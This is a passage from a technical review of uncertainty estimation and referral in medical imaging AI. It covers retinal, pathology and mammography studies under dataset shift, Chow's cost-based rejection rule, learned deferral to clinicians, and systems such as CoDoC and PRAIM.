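| Mean-field ensemble | 87.8, 95.4 | 87.0, 93.7, 94.0 | 93.2, 94.9, 94.2 |
| Radial ensemble | 74.2, 83.4 | 69.0, 79.8, 86.7 | 91.8, 78.6, 60.9 |
| Function-space ensemble | 90.6, 97.1 | 88.9, 91.1, 89.8 | 94.6, 90.7, 74.1 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 89.3, 96.9 | 88.3, 93.5, 93.8 | 94.1, 94.9, 92.4 |

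Referral can lower AUC on the retained cases merely by changing the mix of patients, but it also barely improved dropout's accuracy. Dropout misclassified 132 out of 1,000 Indian images. Referring the 500 most uncertain images caught about 72 of these errors, and random referral would have caught 66. The remaining errors had unusually low uncertainty. Among the 30% of images with the lowest entropy, the error rate was 1.9% in the American set and 11.8% in the Indian set, about six times as high, while the error rate over all images was less than 50% higher in the Indian set.

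The usual test of a diagnostic network would not have revealed the problem. Without referral, dropout's AUC was higher on the Indian images (94.0%) than on the American ones (91.4%). Only dropout and its ensemble met the NHS minimum for sensitivity and specificity on the American images, but nearly all the methods met it on the Indian images. Band and colleagues point out that anyone looking only at these figures would conclude that the networks were ready for use in India.

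Mean-field variational inference was one of the best methods on the Indian images, although it had been one of the weaker ones on the American images. Its accuracy rose by eight points when it referred half of the Indian images, and its AUC held up even at 70% referral. This advantage was fragile, however. Band and colleagues repeated the benchmark with training settings chosen on a mixture of American and Indian validation images, which should have improved performance on the Indian test images. Instead, the mean-field networks' average accuracy on those images over all referral rates fell slightly, from 90.5% to 89.9%.

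### Where the confident errors come from

A high AUC with a lower accuracy suggests that the networks ranked the Indian patients well but their scores had shifted relative to the cutoff of 0.5. Moving all the scores in one direction leaves the AUC unchanged but changes which images are closest to 0.5 and therefore get the highest entropy. If the point where healthy and diseased eyes are hard to tell apart moves from 0.5 to 0.9, referral by entropy sends the wrong images to the expert. An image scored 0.9 is then as likely to be healthy as diseased, but its entropy is only 0.47 bits, so it may well not be referred.

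This explanation is an inference, but another of Band and colleagues' measures supports it and indicates the direction of the shift. The area under the precision-recall curve is low when few of the patients tested are diseased and many of those few have low scores. On the Indian images, dropout started at 88.8% on this measure and averaged 91.6% over all referral rates. The average could hardly be so high if the confident cases were mostly eyes called healthy, with missed disease among them. More likely, they were mostly eyes the network correctly called diseased, plus healthy or mildly affected eyes it wrongly called diseased.

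The harm from confident false alarms would depend on how the screening programme uses the software's diagnosis. If a person checks every image that the software calls diseased, the false alarms would waste time but would not cause anyone to lose their sight. If the programme acts on the diagnosis directly, they would lead to needless appointments.

A possible cause is that features familiar from the training set had a different meaning in the Indian photographs. Band and colleagues describe blur, dim backgrounds and artefacts around the edge of the retina in these images. Given its training, the network would treat an artefact that resembles a small haemorrhage as strong evidence of disease. All versions of the network could then agree on the wrong answer, and neither predictive entropy nor mutual information would be high.

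Disease was also more common in the Indian set, where 40.7% of eyes had moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with 19.2% of the American test images. A change in prevalence alone can make probabilities misleading. If diseased eyes look the same in both places and so do healthy ones, and prevalence changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the correct odds of disease for an image are

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

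Here $p$ is the probability that was correct at the old site. When prevalence doubles from 20% to 40%, each image's odds of disease grow by a factor of 2.67. An image with a probability of 0.27 at the old site now has a 50% chance of showing disease, and one with 0.5 has a 73% chance. A network that still uses the old probabilities will wrongly rank the second image as more uncertain than the first.

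To check whether prevalence explained their result, Band and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 Indian images in which disease was as common as in the American images. Referral worked slightly better on this sample, but at high referral rates it still worked far worse than on American images. The ranking of the methods barely changed. The cause therefore lies mainly in the photographs, the patients or the grading.

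### Disease more severe than any in training

In the second experiment, Band and colleagues trained the networks on 33,545 images of eyes with no worse than moderate retinopathy and tested them on 3,524 images of severe or proliferative disease. All the test images belong to the diseased class, so accuracy equals sensitivity and the AUC can't be calculated.

| Method | Accuracy, all severe cases | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
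|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mean-field | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% |
| Function-space | 68.6% | 88.5% | 99.6% |
| Radial | 52.0% | 59.3% | 63.9% |

Dropout came close to perfect accuracy at a referral rate of about 50%, while the deterministic network needed a rate nearly 20 percentage points higher. Mean-field variational inference, which had done well in India, did worse than the deterministic network. Mean-field, deterministic and rank-1 networks also missed some severe cases while assigning them low uncertainty, which is the kind of error referral is least able to prevent.

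Dropout succeeded without giving the unfamiliar images higher uncertainty. In random pairs of one severe case and one case from the familiar test set, it gave the severe case the higher entropy only 34.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ensemble of radial networks did so 79.7% of the time, but it detected only 54.4% of the severe cases. Severe retinopathy mostly shows the signs of moderate retinopathy in a stronger form, so the dropout networks classified most of it correctly and with confidence. A hospital would want this behaviour, but a test that rewards high uncertainty on new kinds of images would give it a lower score.

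### A Finnish hospital, and India again

Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022) asked in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification* whether results from public collections carry over to a hospital's own images. They trained one set of networks on photographs from the clinical workflow of the Central Finland Health Care District and another on the American images. They tested both sets on American, Finnish, French and Indian photographs, comparing a deterministic network with nine Bayesian methods and ensembles.

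For the two-class task, referral by entropy helped the American-trained dropout network on three of the four collections. When it referred half of the Finnish images, AUC rose from 94.4% to 97.3%. On the French collection, Messidor-2, AUC rose from 96.9% to 99.7%, in line with the gain Leibig and colleagues found on the original Messidor images. On the fourth collection, the Indian APTOS set that RETINA also uses, AUC fell from 95.2% to 92.7% at 30% referral and 86.2% at 50%.

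All ten American-trained methods had a lower AUC on the Indian images. Mean-field variational inference fell from 95.6% to 85.2%, a larger loss than dropout's, so its robustness in RETINA does not seem to generalize. Both studies confirm that referral can fail on APTOS, but together they count as only one example of a difficult site. Networks trained in Finland also did poorly on the Indian images. Dropout's AUC on those images fell from 85.6% to 80.7% at 50% referral, while on images from its own hospital it rose from 96.9% to 98.6%.

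Jaskari and colleagues also trained networks to predict all five grades and measured agreement with the graders by quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of images with true grade $i$ and predicted grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. Errors of two grades count four times as much as errors of one. These are the results for the American-trained dropout network with 0%, 30% and 50% of images referred, multiplied by 100:

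| Test images | Kappa, referral by entropy | Kappa, referral by QWK-Risk |
|---|---|---|
| American | 79.9, 80.0, 79.5 | 79.9, 90.6, 92.0 |
| Finnish | 67.7, 47.2, 32.6 | 67.7, 77.5, 79.6 |
| French | 81.8, 89.5, 88.5 | 81.8, 91.7, 94.0 |
| Indian | 83.0, 91.2, 95.9 | 83.0, 79.0, 51.4 |

Jaskari and colleagues derived a score called QWK-Risk from the expected loss under kappa. Using it fixed referral on the Finnish images but made referral fail on the Indian ones, where entropy had worked well. A hospital in another country could not have known in advance which score to use.

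Some of these swings may come from the measure, because kappa, like AUC, depends on which patients remain after referral. If a network retains 98 healthy eyes and two with moderate disease and classifies all 100 as healthy, its accuracy is 98% but its kappa is zero. Kappa can therefore fall even when the error rate doesn't rise.

Jaskari and colleagues suspect that inconsistent grading is part of the problem. No grading scheme covers treated eyes, so hospitals may give quite different grades to severe disease that has been treated. When a photograph is poor, graders may also rely on what they expect from the patient's age or type of diabetes. The same image can then have different labels in two countries, and a network cannot detect this from the image.

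### Other hospitals, organs and diseases

Results in pathology are more encouraging, at least when only the hospital changes. In *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020) trained networks on slides from six sites to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They used three test sets, each further from the training data than the last. The first came from hospitals that had contributed to training, the second came from a new hospital, and the third showed colon cancer in the lymph nodes instead of breast cancer. They compared a standard network with dropout (50 passes), an ensemble of five networks, and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels.

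| Test slides | Accuracy, standard and dropout | Calibration error, standard, dropout and ensemble | Failure AUC, standard, dropout and ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hospitals | 90.5%, 91.0% | 4.9, 4.6, 2.1 | 0.83, 0.84, 0.84 |
| New hospital | 94.3%, 93.8% | 2.1, 2.6, 0.6 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 |
| Colon cancer | 79.0%, 78.0% | 11.8, 13.3, 7.5 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.79 |

At the new hospital, accuracy did not fall and the scores could still be used to find errors, though somewhat less well. Training on several sites may have helped, since the networks of Syrykh and colleagues, trained on slides from one hospital, had done badly on slides from elsewhere. On colon cancer slides, the error rate was more than double that at the familiar hospitals, and all the methods became overconfident. Dropout was the worst calibrated of the three methods in the table, both at the new hospital and on the colon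 slides.

Thagaard and colleagues also tested the networks on squamous cell carcinoma from the head and neck, a cancer absent from training. As with severe retinopathy, the networks were mostly right, telling tumour from normal tissue with about 89% accuracy, but they did not flag the cancer as new. A dropout threshold strict enough to flag 95% of the new tumour would also have flagged 99.3% of the familiar material. A pathologist would want to know about an unexpected type of cancer even if the software had correctly called it a tumour. Thagaard and colleagues conclude that the methods are suitable for the disease and organ they were trained on, but should not be expected to flag new abnormalities.

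Later studies also favour ensembles. In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (2022), Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues tested dropout, deep ensembles and test-time augmentation on slides from another medical centre and on a rare subtype of cancer. The uncertainty scores flagged between 70% and 90% of the errors, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing how many correct predictions were also flagged. *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* (2023) found that combining several networks generally improved the uncertainty estimates and made them more robust, while the other methods, including dropout, gave no systematic gain.

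Skin disease is a harder case because a clinic sees many conditions that are too rare to train on. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) separates 26 known conditions, such as acne, eczema and melanoma, from a long list of unseen ones that includes impetigo, cellulitis and compulsive hair-pulling. A network that must choose among the 26 will misclassify every patient with an unseen condition, so here, unlike with severe retinopathy, a detector of unfamiliar images would also catch errors.

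### A fixed threshold at a new site

The experiments on retinal images refer a fixed share of each test set, which assumes that someone has already adjusted the threshold to the new site. If a hospital installs software with a fixed threshold, the software may refer far too few cases or far too many.

In RETINA, a threshold set on the American images would usually refer too few of the Indian ones. Dropout gave a random Indian image a higher entropy than a random American image in only 37.6% of pairs. Averaged over thresholds set at every possible American referral rate, it would therefore refer 50% of the American images and 37.6% of the Indian ones. The networks made more errors on the Indian images but would have sent a smaller share of them to an expert. The deterministic network also scored 37.6%, and the best of the twelve methods, the ensemble of mean-field networks, reached 52.4%,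 barely above chance.

The lymphoma networks of Syrykh and colleagues failed in the opposite direction, by referring too many slides. At their threshold, they rejected at most a tenth of the home hospital's slides but more than half of those from outside. Over-referral is the safer failure because staff notice it within days. When the referral rate stays low while errors accumulate, staff don't notice unless someone checks the cases that were not referred.

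Thresholds can fail without any move to a new hospital. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, chose thresholds on validation slides and applied them unchanged to held-out test slides. On CAMELYON17, a collection of lymph node slides, the thresholds carried over only for the two versions of their own method, not for dropout or a deep ensemble. But thresholds can also transfer to data from elsewhere. Dolezal and colleagues chose thresholds on training data, applied them to two outside collections of lung cancer slides, and kept an accuracy of at least 97.5% on high-confidence patients.

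A change of scanner alone can cause the problem. Many recent pathology systems build on foundation models, large networks that learn general features from huge numbers of unlabelled slides. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that these models give different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study in which researchers scanned the same slides on several scanners. AUC stayed largely stable but calibration changed with the scanner, and larger models were not reliably more robust. Because the predicted probabilities shift, a threshold chosen on one scanner has a different effect on another, much as in the Indian retinal images.

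### Remedies and their results

Band and colleagues used 733 Indian images as a validation set to choose training settings, such as the learning rate and the dropout rate, but did not train on them. They scored each combination of settings by its average accuracy across all referral rates on a balanced mixture of American and Indian images. This tuning raised the average accuracy on the Indian test images for eight of the twelve methods and lowered it for four. Dropout improved from 88.9% to 90.8%, the function-space ensemble from 90.9% to 94.3%, and the radial ensemble from 80.8% to 94.6%. Dropout's average accuracy on the American images fell by only 0.2 points, to 96.6%, so tuning closed about a quarter of its gap between the two countries.

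A few hundred local images with reliable diagnoses are therefore worth having, even if they do not solve the problem. Perhaps more importantly, a hospital can also use them to draw a retention curve and check whether referral works on its images before any patient depends on the system. The Indian retention curves would have shown immediately that it did not.

**Recalibration.** With two classes, entropy ranks images by how close $z$, the difference between the raw scores for disease and health, is to zero. Adding a constant $b$ to $z$ can repair the referral ranking, whereas temperature scaling can't, because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. A hospital could estimate $b$ from local images with known diagnoses. This should help when the scores have shifted but the order of the patients is still right, as the high AUC suggests for the Indian images. Band and colleagues did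 not try it. Adding a constant can't correct for an artefact that the network mistakes for a lesion in some images and not in others.

**Separate detectors of unfamiliar inputs.** *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks* (Linmans and van der Laak, 2020) used disagreement among one network's ten output branches to detect unfamiliar tissue. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, this network wrongly flagged 28.9% of the familiar ones, compared with 48.3% for dropout and 43.4% for an ensemble of ten networks. Its lead is uncertain because the 95% intervals are wide, at 12% to 46% for the branched network and 27% to 68% for dropout. In the experiment by Thagaard and colleagues, mixup best detected the new type of cancer, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.60 for dropout, but it had the lowest accuracy on all four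 test sets.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images has limited use after a hospital buys a new scanner, because it would flag every image, and referring them all would amount to switching the software off. Detectors are more useful for single odd cases, such as a slide from the wrong organ, or as an alarm that prompts staff to retest the system.

**Ensembles of different models.** The method of Tchokponhoue and colleagues runs each slide through five foundation models that differ in size, training method and amount of training data, adds a small trained classifier to each and averages their predictions. During training, a penalty pulls the five predictions towards one another to make their remaining disagreement more informative. One version omits a second penalty on the models' internal features. When trained on one collection of lymph node slides and tested on another, this version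 separated errors from correct predictions with a failure AUC equivalent to 0.83, better than dropout or a deep ensemble. On CAMELYON17, however, it classified slides about as well as the best single models, and a hospital would have to run five large networks on every slide. The researchers also warn that too much agreement may damage the uncertainty estimates.

**Removing the difference between scanners.** Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, predict how a scanner changes a foundation model's features by comparing a region with others on the same slide. Their correction needs a single scan at the new site and reduced the distance between features from different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) argues that correcting only the final features can't remove the difference entirely, and instead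 retrains the model so that its features depend less on the scanner, starting in the earlier layers. Smaller distances should help a referral threshold set at one site work at another, but they are an indirect measure, and a hospital would need to know how many errors remain among the cases it doesn't refer.

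## Setting a referral threshold or learning when to defer

A retention curve shows how accurate a model would be on the cases it keeps at every referral rate, but a hospital has to choose one rate. It can set a threshold on the model's output based on the number of cases its experts have time to review, the accuracy it wants on the retained cases, or the costs of errors and reviews. Learned deferral also uses records of human decisions, so that a case goes to a human only if the human is likely to do better than the model.

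### Budgets and accuracy targets

The easiest way to set a referral threshold is to base it on the share of images that experts can review. If they can review 10%, the hospital collects uncertainty scores for a few hundred local images and sets the threshold at the value that 10% of the scores exceed. The workload is then predictable until a new scanner or a different mix of patients shifts the scores.

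The number of errors experts catch within a given review budget depends on the referral rule as well as the uncertainty score. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* compares rules that send individual pixels of an outline for review. With a budget of 10% of pixels, a single threshold on dropout uncertainty removed 14.7% of the errors, not much more than the 10% that random selection would remove. Another rule, also using dropout, concentrated the same budget on the riskiest pixels and removed 38.6%.

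To meet an accuracy target, such as 95%, the hospital lowers the threshold until the retained validation images reach it. This accuracy estimate is often imprecise. If 200 retained images include 10 errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the true error rate runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. The estimate is also slightly optimistic if the hospital chose the threshold for its performance on those same images. Sharma calls the 5% referral rate from the brain MRI study a candidate setting, not a validated rule, because the test included no atypical or degraded scans.

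Sometimes no threshold reaches the target. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) tested referral on models that recognise several conditions at once from intensive care data. Deferring the uncertain cases could make performance on the rest substantially worse, even for models that scored well on standard measures. The models gave high uncertainty to correct predictions and low uncertainty to wrong ones, particularly for conditions rare in the data.

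### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the cost-based rule in 1957 and 1970, starting from machines that read printed characters. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a referral costs $c$. If the most likely class has probability $p_{\max}$, choosing it has an expected cost of $1-p_{\max}$. Referral is cheaper when $c < 1-p_{\max}$, so the rule is to refer whenever

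$$p_{\max} < 1-c$$

With two classes, this means referring every patient whose probability of disease lies between $c$ and $1-c$. If $c$ is 0.2, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. If $c$ is above 0.5, no patient is referred, because even a coin toss has a lower expected loss than a referral. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. When $c$ is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

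The band is centred on 0.5, so in this case referral by predictive entropy with a suitable threshold is the same as Chow's rule. But that depends on both kinds of error costing the same. The earlier example with losses of 20, 4 and 1 had a lopsided band because they didn't. In general, if a missed disease costs $L_M$ and a false alarm $L_F$, referral is the cheapest option for a patient with probability of disease $p$ when both $pL_M$ and $(1-p)L_F$ exceed $c$, which gives

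$$\frac{c}{L_M} < p < 1-\frac{c}{L_F}$$

If the penalty is 20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral, the model should refer every patient whose probability of disease is between 0.025 and 0.5.

| Probability of disease | Expected cost of "healthy" | Expected cost of "diseased" | Cost of referral | Cheapest action | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Healthy | 0.08 bits |
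| 0.10 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Refer | 0.47 bits |
| 0.40 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Refer | 0.97 bits |
| 0.60 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Diseased | 0.97 bits |
| 0.90 | 18 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Diseased | 0.47 bits |

No entropy threshold can reproduce the band. A threshold low enough to refer everyone in it, about 0.17 bits, would also refer everyone with a probability of disease between 0.5 and 0.975, for whom declaring disease has a lower expected loss than referral. A threshold that refers only patients between 0.3 and 0.7 would require fewer reviews, but it would declare healthy a patient whose probability of disease is 0.2, at an expected loss of 4, eight times that of a referral.

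Probabilities need to be accurate near the lower edge of the band, because a patient at 0.02 goes home and one at 0.03 sees an expert. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which never happens in practice. It describes an alternative that chooses two points on the ROC curve to minimise the total cost on real cases. The two cutoffs can be useful even if the scores between them are not true probabilities.

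### When the expert makes mistakes too

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every referral, as if the expert were always right. Suppose instead that the expert detects 90% of diseased patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, whatever the model's score. The expected loss from a referral is then 0.5 for the review, plus $20 \times 0.1p$ for missed disease, plus $0.1(1-p)$ for false alarms, which adds up to $0.6 + 1.9p$.

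With this expert, the referral band shrinks from 0.025–0.5 to about 0.033–0.138. A patient with a 0.3 probability of disease should no longer see the expert, because referral would cost 1.17 and declaring disease only 0.7. Referral costs this much because the expert's decision replaces the model's, and the expert would miss one in ten diseased patients at a cost of 20 each. An expert who took the model's score into account might do better.

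Every threshold on uncertainty, Bayesian or not, uses a score that measures how unsure the model is and contains no information about the human. This is a weakness because the accuracy of the whole system depends on how much better the human does than the model on the referred cases.

The cases that are hard for a model can overlap considerably with those that are hard for people. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto reports on a Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom. According to RSNA, an association of radiologists, Verboom's system computes a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. Two radiologists read the exams with high uncertainty, and the system decides the rest from the probability alone. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the number of recalls or detected cancers. But Verboom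 told Allegretto that the radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams with high uncertainty. It therefore makes sense to have two radiologists read these exams instead of one.

### Learning to defer: Madras, Pitassi and Zemel

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named learned deferral and set out its basic form in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Their example is a network that is poor at recognising melanoma without pigment. An uncertainty threshold would refer these lesions to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the network should decide.

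They train the model on the errors of the whole system. Write $s_i = 1$ if case $i$ goes to the human and 0 if the model decides, $\ell_{M,i}$ for the model's loss on that case, and $\ell_{H,i}$ for the human's. The total loss is

$$\sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,\ell_{M,i} + s_i\,(\ell_{H,i} + \gamma)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is an optional charge for the human's time. Replacing $\ell_{H,i}$ with a constant gives a model that rejects cases at a fixed price, as in Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues proved that the two are equivalent if the human has the same loss on every case.

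The simpler version of the method sets two thresholds on an existing model's score and defers cases that score between them. A second version trains a network that takes both the score and the case and computes the probability of deferring. An appendix describes a third, in which a Bayesian neural network estimates uncertainty from the spread of its predictions.

Records of real decisions were hard to get, so Madras and colleagues simulated the human with a second network that had extra information. When predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, the simulated human was wrong in 24% of cases and the model in 29%. To imitate a human who judges one group less accurately, they flipped the simulated human's predictions for defendants below the average age with a probability of 30%, which made it less accurate overall than the model.

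The network that took the case as input learned to defer more often on older defendants. At every deferral rate, it was more accurate than a model trained with a fixed penalty for each rejected case, and the best combinations of human and model outperformed either alone. The two-threshold version could not adapt to age because it used only the score, which can be the same for a young and an old defendant. A threshold on dropout uncertainty has the same limitation.

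### An extra output for deferral

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a way to train such a rule with almost no change to an ordinary network:

1. Collect training cases with the true class $y$ and the answer $m$ that the human gave.
2. Give the network one output for each class and an extra one, written $\bot$, for "defer". A single softmax gives each of them a share.
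3. Train the network to minimise the loss below.
4. For a new case, defer if the extra output is at least as large as every class output. Otherwise choose the class with the largest output.

If $q_k$ is the share for output $k$, the loss for one case is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_\bot$$

The first term is the usual training loss and raises the share of the true class. The second raises the share of the defer output, but applies only if the human was right. On cases the human got wrong, the network trains as an ordinary classifier.

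Let $\eta_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for a given input and $h$ the probability that the human is right on it. Mozannar and Sontag showed that the loss is smallest when

$$q_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+h}, \qquad q_\bot = \frac{h}{1+h}$$

All the shares have the same denominator, so the defer output is the largest exactly when $h$ is at least as large as the highest $\eta_k$. The network therefore defers when the human is at least as likely to be right as the model, which minimises the system's errors. This is Chow's rule with the human's accuracy on that case in place of the fixed value $1-c$.

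Suppose the model gives one class a probability of 0.7 for an image and the other class 0.3. If humans are right on 80% of such images, the shares for the two classes and for deferring are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the network defers. If humans are right on only 60%, the shares are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the network decides by itself. The model is equally uncertain in both cases, so no uncertainty threshold could separate them.

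A hospital could also train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the human is right, and compare the classifier's confidence with the second model's prediction. Mozannar and Sontag list Monte Carlo dropout among the ways to obtain that confidence. They object that a classifier trained separately cannot specialise. In their example, the human is perfect on the larger of two groups, and a simple classifier trained on both groups separates the classes in neither. A classifier trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the human and concentrate on the smaller one. Joint training matters most when data are scarce or the network is small, because a large network with enough data might fit both groups anyway.

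Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, predict disagreement among doctors. They found that training a model to predict this disagreement directly from the patient's data works better than training a classifier and deriving an uncertainty score from its output. They support this with a theoretical result and with tests on a large medical imaging task. The score is useful for deciding who needs a second opinion, but it is a poor reason to hand a case to a single doctor, since high disagreement means that one doctor's answer is unreliable.

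### Two thresholds on mammograms

The largest clinical tests of deferral come from breast cancer screening, and the three systems described here and in the next two parts use ordinary network scores, not Bayesian uncertainty. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated one of them with 1,193,197 exams from eight German screening sites. Leibig had also led the retinal study with dropout, but this system gives each exam a single score between 0 and 1. It labels exams below a lower threshold as normal and exams above an upper threshold as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest.

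The researchers chose the thresholds on validation exams. In the main version, 97% of cancers score above the lower threshold and 98% of normal exams score below the upper one. These are results from two sites that had supplied no training data, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly sorted out as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
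| The network alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Both, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, thresholds at 97% and 98% (main version) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The network alone was worse than the average radiologist. The main combination was better than either, because the network outperformed the radiologists on exams with extreme scores. The other rows show how the trade-off between sensitivity, specificity and workload depends on the two thresholds.

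The sensitivities include only cancers found at screening, where two radiologists read every exam, so the data omit cancers that both missed. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would accept every automatic result, including the wrong ones.

### CoDoC: deferral around a locked model

Hospitals often can't retrain the software they buy because the manufacturer or the regulator requires it to stay unchanged. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed CoDoC for this situation in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). CoDoC needs only the software's scores, the clinicians' opinions and the true diagnoses for a set of past patients.

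For each possible score $z$, CoDoC estimates whether deferring would help. Suppose the software calls a patient healthy. A clinician could then detect a disease the software missed, or raise a false alarm. Let $Y=1$ mean that the patient has the disease and $C=1$ that the clinician says so. With weight $\lambda$ on sensitivity and $1-\lambda$ on specificity, deferring is worthwhile if

$$\lambda\,p(z, C{=}1 \mid Y{=}1) > (1-\lambda)\,p(z, C{=}1 \mid Y{=}0)$$

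When the software classifies a patient as diseased, the corresponding test weighs the false alarms a clinician would correct against the cases of disease a clinician would wrongly dismiss. CoDoC estimates these distributions by smoothing the past data. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with Leibig and colleagues' approach, which searches for the best thresholds without smoothing. The two gave nearly identical results with large datasets, but CoDoC did better on new patients when it had fewer than about 1,000 cases to learn from.

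| Test | CoDoC, sensitivity and specificity | Clinicians | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferral to double reading | 68.3%, 96.9% | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| US mammograms, second dataset | 96.7%, 90.9% | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.2%, 67.7% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, and its sensitivities are low because they include every cancer found within 39 months. CoDoC cut readings per exam from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The American result is less certain than it looks, because its sensitivities are consistent with a test set of 30 cancers, of which CoDoC and the radiologists each missed one.

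The tuberculosis test used X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka and software from five manufacturers. CoDoC raised specificity for three of the products but brought no significant gain for the two best. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it learn from the test set itself and defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, deferring brought almost no gain, because the radiologists didn't outperform these two products in any range of scores by enough for it to help noticeably. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for referral.

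These were all simulations with past decisions, and no clinician knew that a case had been deferred.

### PRAIM: how radiologists reacted to flags

PRAIM tested a later version of the German software in routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, whose exams 119 radiologists read between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged low-scoring exams as normal, though radiologists still read every exam. If a radiologist judged a high-scoring exam unsuspicious, the software showed an alert called the "safety net". The researchers had set the thresholds on older exams so that about 60% would get the normal tag and 1.5% would trigger the alert.

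Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the software and 38.3 without it. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that in some women would never have caused harm.

The study wasn't randomised. The radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the software, and some used it for exams tagged as normal but switched to another viewer for the rest. The exams read without the software therefore had a higher proportion of cancers, and Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that uses weighting to correct for this difference. The correction seems careful, but the size of the gain depends on it.

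PRAIM also recorded what radiologists did when the software contradicted them. The alert appeared for 2,233 exams that a radiologist had judged unsuspicious, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these, or 48%. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Only later screening rounds will show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for exams with cancer.

Radiologists also overruled the normal tag. In the group read with the software, they recalled 1,905 women whose exams were tagged normal, and 20 of them (about 1%) had cancer, compared with 38% of women recalled after an accepted alert. If nobody had read the exams tagged normal, the programme would have missed those 20 cancers but avoided the other 1,885 recalls.

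Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading exams tagged as normal, 30 seconds on exams without a flag and 99 seconds on those with an alert. Part of this difference must come from the exams themselves, since normal ones are quicker to read. But a radiologist who trusts the tag may also look less carefully, and the study can't separate the two effects.

In PRAIM, the software did not mark exams with middling scores, which are the ones an uncertainty threshold would flag. The study therefore shows how radiologists respond to "normal" and "suspicious", but not how they would respond to "the software is unsure".

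### Comparing thresholds with learned rules

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, made the most direct comparison of learned deferral and uncertainty-based referral. They used 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They trained two learned methods and five uncertainty methods with the same network design, then measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the images that each method did not refer.

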